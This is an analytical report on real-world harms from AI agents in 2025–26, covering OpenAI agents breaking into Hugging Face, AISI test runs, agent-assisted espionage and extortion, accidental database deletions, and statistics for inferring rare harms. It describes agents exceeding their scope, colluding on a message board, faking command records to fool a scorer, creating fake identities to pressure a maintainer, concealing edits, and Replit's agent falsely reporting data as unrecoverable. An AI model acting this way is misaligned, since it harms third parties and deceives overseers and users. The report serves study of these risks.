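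The agents knew they were going beyond their task, though according to both accounts they did not want to hurt Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues searched samples of the transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the test.

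A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and took no part in it. Another noticed that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email complied. Objections like these rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

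The agents seem to have been strongly influenced by what other agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Some ran experiments to help the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own task. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, came under pressure from others, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes the agents developed the habit of unauthorised communication from training in which they were supposed to cooperate.

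The evidence on concealment is less certain. Around 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, in every case as a small test of a way to deceive the scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people. However, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read so much material. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

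OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis covers only a set period in July, so it leaves out the origins of the behaviour in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The investigators also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The totals for messages and participants come from a bulk copy of the board and from transcripts, and are much more certain than any claim that the agents rarely thought something.

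### A capable operation with a mistaken purpose

The operation was much more elaborate than the single threatening email in the blackmail study. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The agents named owners for shared resources and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

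By cooperating, agents on the board could do things that no single agent could. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer handles that answer. The agents left behind scripts that would report to the others after the submission, and at least one script revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

They also made some very poor judgements. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence for consent. Agents overwrote one another's work, and several confidently predicted events from two or three data points and were wrong. Some thought Hugging Face might be hosting the scorer or the software they were supposed to attack, but the investigators found no evidence of this. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, and OpenAI says that none of their efforts improved their scores.

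As in the earlier tests of planning, the agents did well on the steps they could check but missed the flaw in their overall approach, because they had no feedback showing that their theory of the scorer was false. This mistake led them to attack Hugging Face. An agent that understood its situation better would have submitted the flag and stopped.

Having many agents also made up for the unreliability of individual ones. One agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, a second reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds then used it. When an agent crashed itself with a dangerous experiment, the rest warned each other not to repeat it. Tang's doubts about reliability apply much less to a group like this than to a single agent, because the group needs only one success, which every agent can then copy.

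Failed attempts did not lead to quick discovery either. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. Much of the spread through its network happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

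### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case with fewer agents and a different kind of target. It occurred during a test comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent broke out of its test environment, since they all had internet access already.

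In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

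That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

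The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

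AISI's setup made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet for anything but tools, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed such a rule. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

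AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that the people involved, including the maintainer, were part of a fictional exercise. If it thought they were fictional, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Giving that agent an internet connection would still be dangerous, because it couldn't tell real people from fictional ones and the people it wrote to would suffer either way.

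### Anthropic's breaches and the wider record

Two days after AISI shut down its runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. AISI's outcome looks fortunate by comparison, because there a person stood between the code and its users.

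Such behaviour is apparently not rare inside AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers. Few can have been as serious as the July break-in, or they would have made the news too. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

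The table grades the cases by Tang's conditions and the harm levels used here. It counts the damage inside OpenAI's network separately from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case (2026) | Agency | Planning | Success | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | High: agents chose the target and the methods | Many stages, shared among about 700 agents, for a mistaken purpose | Broke in, but gained nothing in their test | 3 |
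| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's research systems, May to July | High | Many stages over several weeks | Caused an outage and took control of a research cluster | 3 |
| AISI's test runs, July | High: an agent invented identities and chose whom to contact | Several stages, with a response when challenged | Failed to get the code accepted | Just above 1 |
| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed in July | Went beyond the test, though the errors in set-up cloud the picture | Unclear | Breached three organisations | At least 2 |

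Hugging Face's losses belong at level 3 because the company could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. If the agents had taken and spread large amounts of customer data, the case would have reached level 4. When the company published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had touched any customer data.

### Poor security or a new danger?

Many security practitioners were less impressed than the press was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. The attacker relied heavily on exposed credentials, and the remedies are old: giving each account as little access as possible, replacing credentials often, and monitoring how automated accounts behave.

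OpenAI's timeline supports this criticism. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents. They recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage in July, the leaders handling the response did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) took the same view. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

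So better security would probably have prevented most of the damage. The organisations can be blamed for that, but it does little to show that the agents are harmless. OpenAI says the agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which ordinary care would not have fixed in advance. Many firms are also less careful than an AI company with its own security team, so an agent that can do serious harm only where security is poor could still do it in many places.

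The critics are also right that most of these agents had been told to hack something. A model told to break into one computer, with its filters off, is doing something only slightly different when it breaks into another. But two earlier agents at OpenAI had no hacking task. The first agent to probe the internal server, on 8 May, was trying to complete a spreadsheet whose source files it couldn't reach. A few days later, an agent that needed a protein database file searched for it on Hugging Face with a login that a user had accidentally exposed. Both did far less than the July agents, but using a stranger's login is already unauthorised access, at level 2.

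Some also dispute the word "rogue", which appears in headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier prefers "genie behavior", which suggests a servant that grants a wish by means its master would never have chosen. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

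Schneier's term fits the AISI case, where the agent used deception to try to solve its assigned challenge. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because many of those agents had drifted away from the task OpenAI gave them. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Agents that ruin their own chance of success to help strangers on a message board are not persisting at an assigned goal. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns behind the incident. "Rogue" is also misleading, because it suggests that the agents had ambitions of their own, and the transcripts contain no good evidence of that.

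In the transcripts, agents discussed at length how to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. This contradicts Fortune, which went further than Carreira and suggested that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating.

The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. If agents are only too literal, clearer instructions should help, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. But OpenAI told its agents to use only the intended flaw and said they would fail otherwise. The agents understood the rule and put enormous effort into getting round it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers want) as of security.

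The July break-in is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were staged to show off powerful new products. Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible, and later reports exposed weeks of mistakes at OpenAI.

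### Tang's claims after July 2026

Hugging Face's production network was a real environment of the kind Tang had not seen, and the agents, at least as a group, had enough agency, reliability and planning to break into it and spread. His statement no longer holds for level 3 harm as a general claim about what agents can do.

His doubts about contrived scenarios are the main objection to the blackmail study, but they don't apply to ExploitGym, because nobody designed it or tuned a prompt to make agents attack a third party. The tests did accidentally share one feature with the blackmail scenario, in which Anthropic deliberately closed off every harmless option. An unsolvable task puts an agent that won't give up in much the same position. People also give agents impossible tasks at work, usually without realising it. They might, for example, ask for a file that no longer exists.

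The other conditions were less like ordinary use. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once and let many run for days, with its public safeguards off. It says the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. A customer who runs one agent with the filters on faces a much smaller risk, which can't be measured from these incidents. The incidents are better evidence of the risk at the companies that build the models, which routinely run large numbers of agents without those protections.

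The harm was modest, but the agents may have been able to do more. They held production credentials and administrator's access at Hugging Face, and at least one could have deleted running machines. They were seeking information about a scorer, so they mostly looked around and copied things. Agents with the same access and a reason to destroy data might have caused a level 4 loss, depending on the company's backups.

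## Harm in ordinary use and in attacks directed by people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test with their public safeguards turned off. Customers use similar models with the safeguards on, and agents built on those models had caused people real losses well before July 2026. In some cases, a spy or criminal chose the goal and an agent did most of the work. In others, an agent doing a legitimate job destroyed data or went beyond what its user wanted.

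### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, breaking into them and sorting through what they contained.

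People made the decisions at a few fixed points. They named the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

Claude and the group also shared the planning. Claude chose many of the intermediate steps, but the group had written software that divided each operation into small tasks, tracked progress and moved the work from one phase to the next.

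Claude also often exaggerated its results and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they did not prevent this attack, in which the operators had to check everything Claude claimed.

Outside critics complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that security firms normally publish, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and fingerprints of their files. Without these traces, nobody else can look for the same intruders or verify Anthropic's account. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also used the report to argue that defenders need it.

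The estimate of 80 to 90% deserves particular caution. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. That speed shows that a program was doing the work, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast and makes no decisions. A measure of effort also gives almost no weight to a two-minute decision to break into a government agency, even though the break-in would not have happened without it.

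If Anthropic's account is right, the harm was probably level 4 on the scale used here, because an organisation cannot get a stolen secret back. Anthropic does not say how much the spies took.

### Theft and extortion in 2026

A year later, criminals, activists and lone individuals were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most damaging involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200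 of its business customers. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all of that work.

People with far fewer resources also stole large amounts of data. A Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person later attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating an approach that had worked once. A single French-speaking activist took around 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

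The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. Attackers could therefore cause this kind of harm without the best available models or further progress in agents, though such progress may make it more common.

The evidence is better than it was for GTG-1002 because Anthropic published technical traces for several of the cases. But it is still one company's account of its own product, and it reports what the criminals took and demanded but not what their victims paid. In the wider ShinyHunters case, ITPro's *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach* reports that police arrested a Dutch man and, a month later, a second man in Jordan. The group had also claimed to have stolen FBI employees' personal data. The FBI confirmed that breach and blamed a contractor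 who had failed to install a security patch. ITPro does not mention AI agents, so the arrests do not corroborate Anthropic's account of how much of the work the agents did.

ShinyHunters has been stealing data since 2019, years before agents could have helped, so extortion on this scale doesn't depend on agents. Anthropic describes agents as letting fewer people rob more victims in less time. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

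The best independent evidence comes from a much less competent criminal. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that OALABS, a malware research group, obtained an intruder's entire working folder. It held logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the researchers could read what he typed and what the agents did in response. He had almost no hacking ability and wrote vague prompts full of typos, yet he broke into at least 14 companies. Claude objected to his requests nine times and Codex once, but he got past the objections with a simple lie.

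This man needed the agents for nearly everything, including advice on which victims might pay the largest ransom. The agents gave him access that he could not have gained by himself, but there is no evidence that he ever made any money. One machine he reached was connected to a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted.

Anthropic found a similar divide among 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk users in how they organised the agents' work rather than in technical skill. This suggests that the more dangerous criminals still plan the overall operation themselves.

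### Accidents with databases and email

Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025 during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The agent deleted the live data anyway and told him, falsely, that it could not be restored. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), Replit's own rollback function brought the data back, which puts the case at level 3. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have been permanent.

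DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, came closer to losing data permanently in February 2026. A coding agent that was moving the site's systems relied on an out-of-date record of what they contained and deleted the production database and its automatic backups. The site got its data back a day later only because Amazon's support staff had an internal copy that the agent could not delete. This case is also at level 3.

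OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta after she had told it to wait for her approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that she believed the agent had lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history to save space. A mail program that required her confirmation for every deletion would have protected her emails even if the agent lost her instruction.

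An agent can delete a database with a single command, whether or not it is skilled. In these accidents, the damage depended mostly on what the owner had allowed the agent to do and whether there was a backup it couldn't access.

Cases like these are common among documented harms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In 92 of them, an AI system failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures harmed somebody. Only three of 86 demonstrations by researchers harmed anybody.

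The researchers warn against reading these figures as failure rates. An agent that almost deletes a database seldom attracts attention, so nearly all the accidents in a registry will be ones that did damage. The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Because every test involves an attacker, a model could pass all of them and still delete a customer's files during routine maintenance.

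### Nearly 700 reports from users

The largest collection of cases from everyday use is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The researchers searched for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not share, or behaving in related ways, because they wanted to answer the objection that such behaviour appears only in artificial tests.

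The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They found about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how clearly it showed scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those describing the same event, which left 698 incidents.

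A score of 5 is a fairly low threshold. It requires clear evidence of something that looks like misbehaviour, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the post not entirely credible. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8 and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 involved the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Open disobedience also counts as "scheming-related", even if the agent conceals nothing.

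On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6's scores matched the researchers' consensus scores slightly better than the two human reviewers' scores matched each other. The scoring is therefore reasonably consistent, but it can't show whether a screenshot is genuine or whether the user described the context fairly. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary errors, and they accept that some false reports may remain.

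The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use these comparisons to argue that growing discussion on X cannot explain the increase. That seems right, but neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. Five times as many agents would produce about five times as many incidents even if each agent behaved as before.

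Use did grow sharply in the same period. OpenClaw became popular at the end of January 2026, and more than 100,000 people soon gave it extensive control of their computers, according to Mondaq's *What Is OpenClaw, And Why Should You Care?* (2026). The month with the most incidents followed shortly afterwards. People may also have become quicker to photograph and post the dramatic evidence agents leave, such as a log in which an agent deletes a folder and apologises. The study can't separate these effects from a real change in how models behave.

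It is much stronger as evidence that the behaviour exists outside laboratories. Agents ignored direct instructions, got round restrictions and lied to ordinary users who were not trying to provoke them. The researchers found no catastrophic case. In one example, coding agents got round a block on deleting files and destroyed important ones. This is level 3 harm if the user had a copy and level 4 if not.

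METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller list with firmer sources. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 24 from public documents, mainly Anthropic's system cards, and believes most of these happened in real use. The rest came from METR's own evaluations or from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone to some degree. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine checks could have caught every case. People running agents at home are unlikely to make such checks.

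### Bank accounts and a Pentagon network

In October 2026 Axios reported that major American banks had found unapproved agents operating inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents access themselves. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that people gave an assistant their login, or connected it through a service that shares financial data, so that it could help them manage their money. Most banks' rules require a human to log in.

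Madison Mills, who reported the story for Axios, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that most of the agents were following their users' instructions without the bank's permission, and that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts. Some appeared to go further than instructed, for example by phoning a bank with a complaint before consulting the account holder. David Sacks, who had also dismissed the blackmail study, said that most of the activity was "in no way cyberattacks", and here the reporting largely supports him.

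The scale is uncertain. Morgan Stanley said it had observed no unauthorised agents on its platforms. The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, who receives a daily count of the agents the firm blocks, said "it's not many", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. Banks had also stopped some transactions that agents attempted with customers' own passwords. The harm reported so far is therefore at level 1 or 2. A mistaken transfer could still easily cost one customer a great deal. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* warns that the bank would probably not have to repay a customer who had willingly handed over the login.

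The Pentagon case could be more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. On 29 October 2026, Wired reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Defense Department system used by several intelligence agencies. The system is on an unclassified network but holds information the government restricts. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the contractor's login gave the agent administrator access, and the agent wrote code and set up cloud servers on the system for about two months.

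Wired's unnamed sources said the agent appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* treats the password leak as confirmed, but IBTimes UK and The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) are more cautious. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, but it did not tell Wired who carried it out. The Pentagon declined to comment. There is no public evidence that anyone used the leaked material.

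If the sources are right, this is probably harm at level 3, since the contractor can change the passwords. It would be level 4 if a hostile government obtained the map, because nobody could take it back. The reports don't explain why the agent contacted the website. It may have sent the data deliberately or as a side effect of using an online tool, so the case is poor evidence about agency, but it is better evidence of how much a person can put at risk by giving an agent a password.

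### What came from the agent and what came from people

The table shows who contributed what in the main cases. The harm levels are estimates because the public accounts leave out much of what the victims lost.

| Case | From the agent | From people and permissions | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Most of the hands-on work and many intermediate steps | Targets, the order of the phases, approvals, checks on false results | Probably 4 |
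| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Speed, technical knowledge and, in one breach, nearly all the work | Targets, review of the stolen data | 4 |
| The amateur with 14 victims | Almost all the skill and planning | A list of targets and a lie | At least 2 |
| Replit, July 2025 | One destructive act against instructions, then a false report | Permission to delete live data | 3 |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | One mistaken deletion | Control of both the database and its backups | 3 |
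| Agents in bank accounts, 2026 | A few steps that nobody had requested | The customer's login | 1 or 2 |
| Pentagon network, 2026 | Coding work and, apparently, a leak | Administrator access | Probably 3, if the reports are right |

In the worst attacks, therefore, agents and people together met Tang's three conditions. The agents had enough agency and technical planning to get through a network, while people decided what the operation was for and caught the agents' mistakes. When Tang spoke in June 2025, it may have seemed natural to require that an agent meet all three conditions by itself. Within a few months, attackers made that requirement irrelevant by supplying whatever the agent lacked.

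Today's agents can carry out large data thefts from poorly protected organisations if somebody directs them. They can also wipe out a company's records by accident. A model no better than the one at DataTalks.Club could cause a level 4 accident if the owner of the data had no copy outside the agent's reach. A hospital that gave an agent control over both its patient records and their backups would be taking that risk now.

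An agent would have to improve a good deal to carry out GTG-1002's operation without human operators. It would need to recognise its own false results, since no operator would be checking them, and judge which stolen files were valuable. In an extortion, it would also have to bargain with the victim and collect the money without being traced. The amateur's failure to earn anything suggests that these steps add considerable difficulty even after a successful break-in.

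Strong security also limits what attackers can do with agents. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies was really after an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, using agents throughout, but all of the attempts failed.

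## What it means that worse harm has not been seen

None of the cases described so far comes close to a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it. Either agents can't yet do such harm, or they can but haven't. Speaking to NBC News, Tang leaned towards the first explanation but conceded that the second was quite possible.

In probability theory, failing to see something is evidence against it only to the extent that one would expect to see it if it were there. A glance into a kitchen can rule out a horse, but it is only weak evidence against a mouse, which would probably be hiding.

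Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that agents are capable of some harm. Let d be the chance that capable agents would have caused it by now and that the public would know. If no such harm is on record, the probability becomes:

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the starting probability, p, is 50%. If capable agents had only a 20% chance of visibly causing worse harm by now, the fact that none has been seen lowers the probability to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. If they had a 90% chance, it falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. The table gives the result for three values of p.

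| Chance that capable agents would have shown it by now | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

Two people who both start at 80% can therefore end up at 76% and 29% after looking at the same record, because they disagree about how visible the harm would have been. They could investigate that by examining logs, permissions and reporting.

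Missing evidence counts for something whenever d is above zero. People often answer arguments like Tang's with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is right about small trials, where d is low, but wrong as a general law. The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) used the slogan as the title of a paper criticizing the habit of treating a trial without a statistically significant result as proof that a treatment makes no difference. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes a trial whose researchers had concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against ear infections. Their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that the data leave open, still included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

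Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, doubts that scientists reason this way. Researchers who study the distant past seldom think they are likely to find any given trace, yet they still draw conclusions when one is missing. Brewer thinks such arguments are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. The lack of reported AI harm has been useful in this way. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched millions of posts on X partly because critics had claimed that scheming appears only in artificial tests. But a company deciding whether to give an agent its passwords still needs a rough idea of the probability of harm, which requires an estimate of d.

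### The rule of three

In a laboratory, d is fairly easy to work out, because the researchers know how many runs they made. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a rule of thumb for such cases in 1983. If none of n patients suffers some event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains where the 3 comes from. If an event has probability r on each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. At the usual 5% error level, the largest r compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

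Eypasch wanted to warn surgeons who claimed that keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. None of the published series that Eypasch examined reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

No model blackmailed anyone in the control condition of Anthropic's blackmail study, which ran each model 100 times. By the rule of three, the upper limit on each model's blackmail rate is 3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 runs of each model without blackmail. Even at that lower limit, an agent that did a million tasks a day under the same conditions could make 100 threats a day.

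Pooling the 16 models gives 1,600 clean runs and an upper limit of about 0.2%, but that limit applies only to the average rate across the models. If 15 of them never blackmailed anyone and the sixteenth did so 3% of the time, the average would be just under 0.2%, so the pooled limit doesn't rule out a much higher rate in a single model.

The 3% is also only an upper limit, and treating it as the likely rate will lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations. A company that budgeted for 30,000 blackmail attempts per million tasks, based on the 3%, would probably waste money.

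Their remedy is to start from a prior, a probability distribution representing what one already knows, and update it with the clean runs. They add that priors meant to express ignorance can produce conflicting estimates. After 100 clean runs, one common choice, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives a 1 in 102 chance of blackmail on the next run. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1 in 202. Someone with real background knowledge might start from an expected rate of 1 in 10,000, with about as much confidence as 10,000 earlier runs would justify. The same 100 runs would lower that estimate only to 1 in 10,100.

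### Why the rule breaks down for agents in use

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the situations one cares about, but neither assumption holds for deployed agents.

Anthropic's 100 control runs all took place in one fictional company with one set of emails. They put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves in that company, but they provide almost no information about other companies. Suppose a developer tests 300 workplaces 100 times each and sees no misbehavior in any of the 30,000 runs. If runs in the same workplace nearly always end the same way, the developer has only about 300 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of workplaces where the agent misbehaves is then 1%, a hundred times higher than it would be if all 30,000 runs were independent.

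Agents can also affect one another. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, partly because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created. A long record without incidents can end suddenly when one agent finds a way around a barrier and the others copy it.

Sampling is a worse problem, because nobody assigns agents to jobs at random. Companies tend to start agents on narrow tasks, with a person checking the output, and widen their permissions if all goes well. The agent's good record then comes from conditions that no longer apply. For example, an agent that has drafted 30,000 emails for review without a bad one has not been tested on what it does when nobody reviews them.

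Unlike a laboratory test, a deployment also has no researcher who reads the result of every run, so harm can go unnoticed. If only a fraction s of harmful events would be discovered, the limit becomes 3/(ns). If a company has run an agent on 30,000 tasks without a complaint, and one victim in ten would notice the harm and complain, the company can only be confident that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. If only one victim in a hundred would do so, the limit rises to 1 in 100.

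### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test in which the model never misbehaves. Most evaluations record whether a model misbehaved in response to each query. Jones and colleagues measure how close it came, using the query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request for a chemical weapon recipe 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, although a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal.

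Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore study Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extreme events, they assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to numbers of queries they have not tried.

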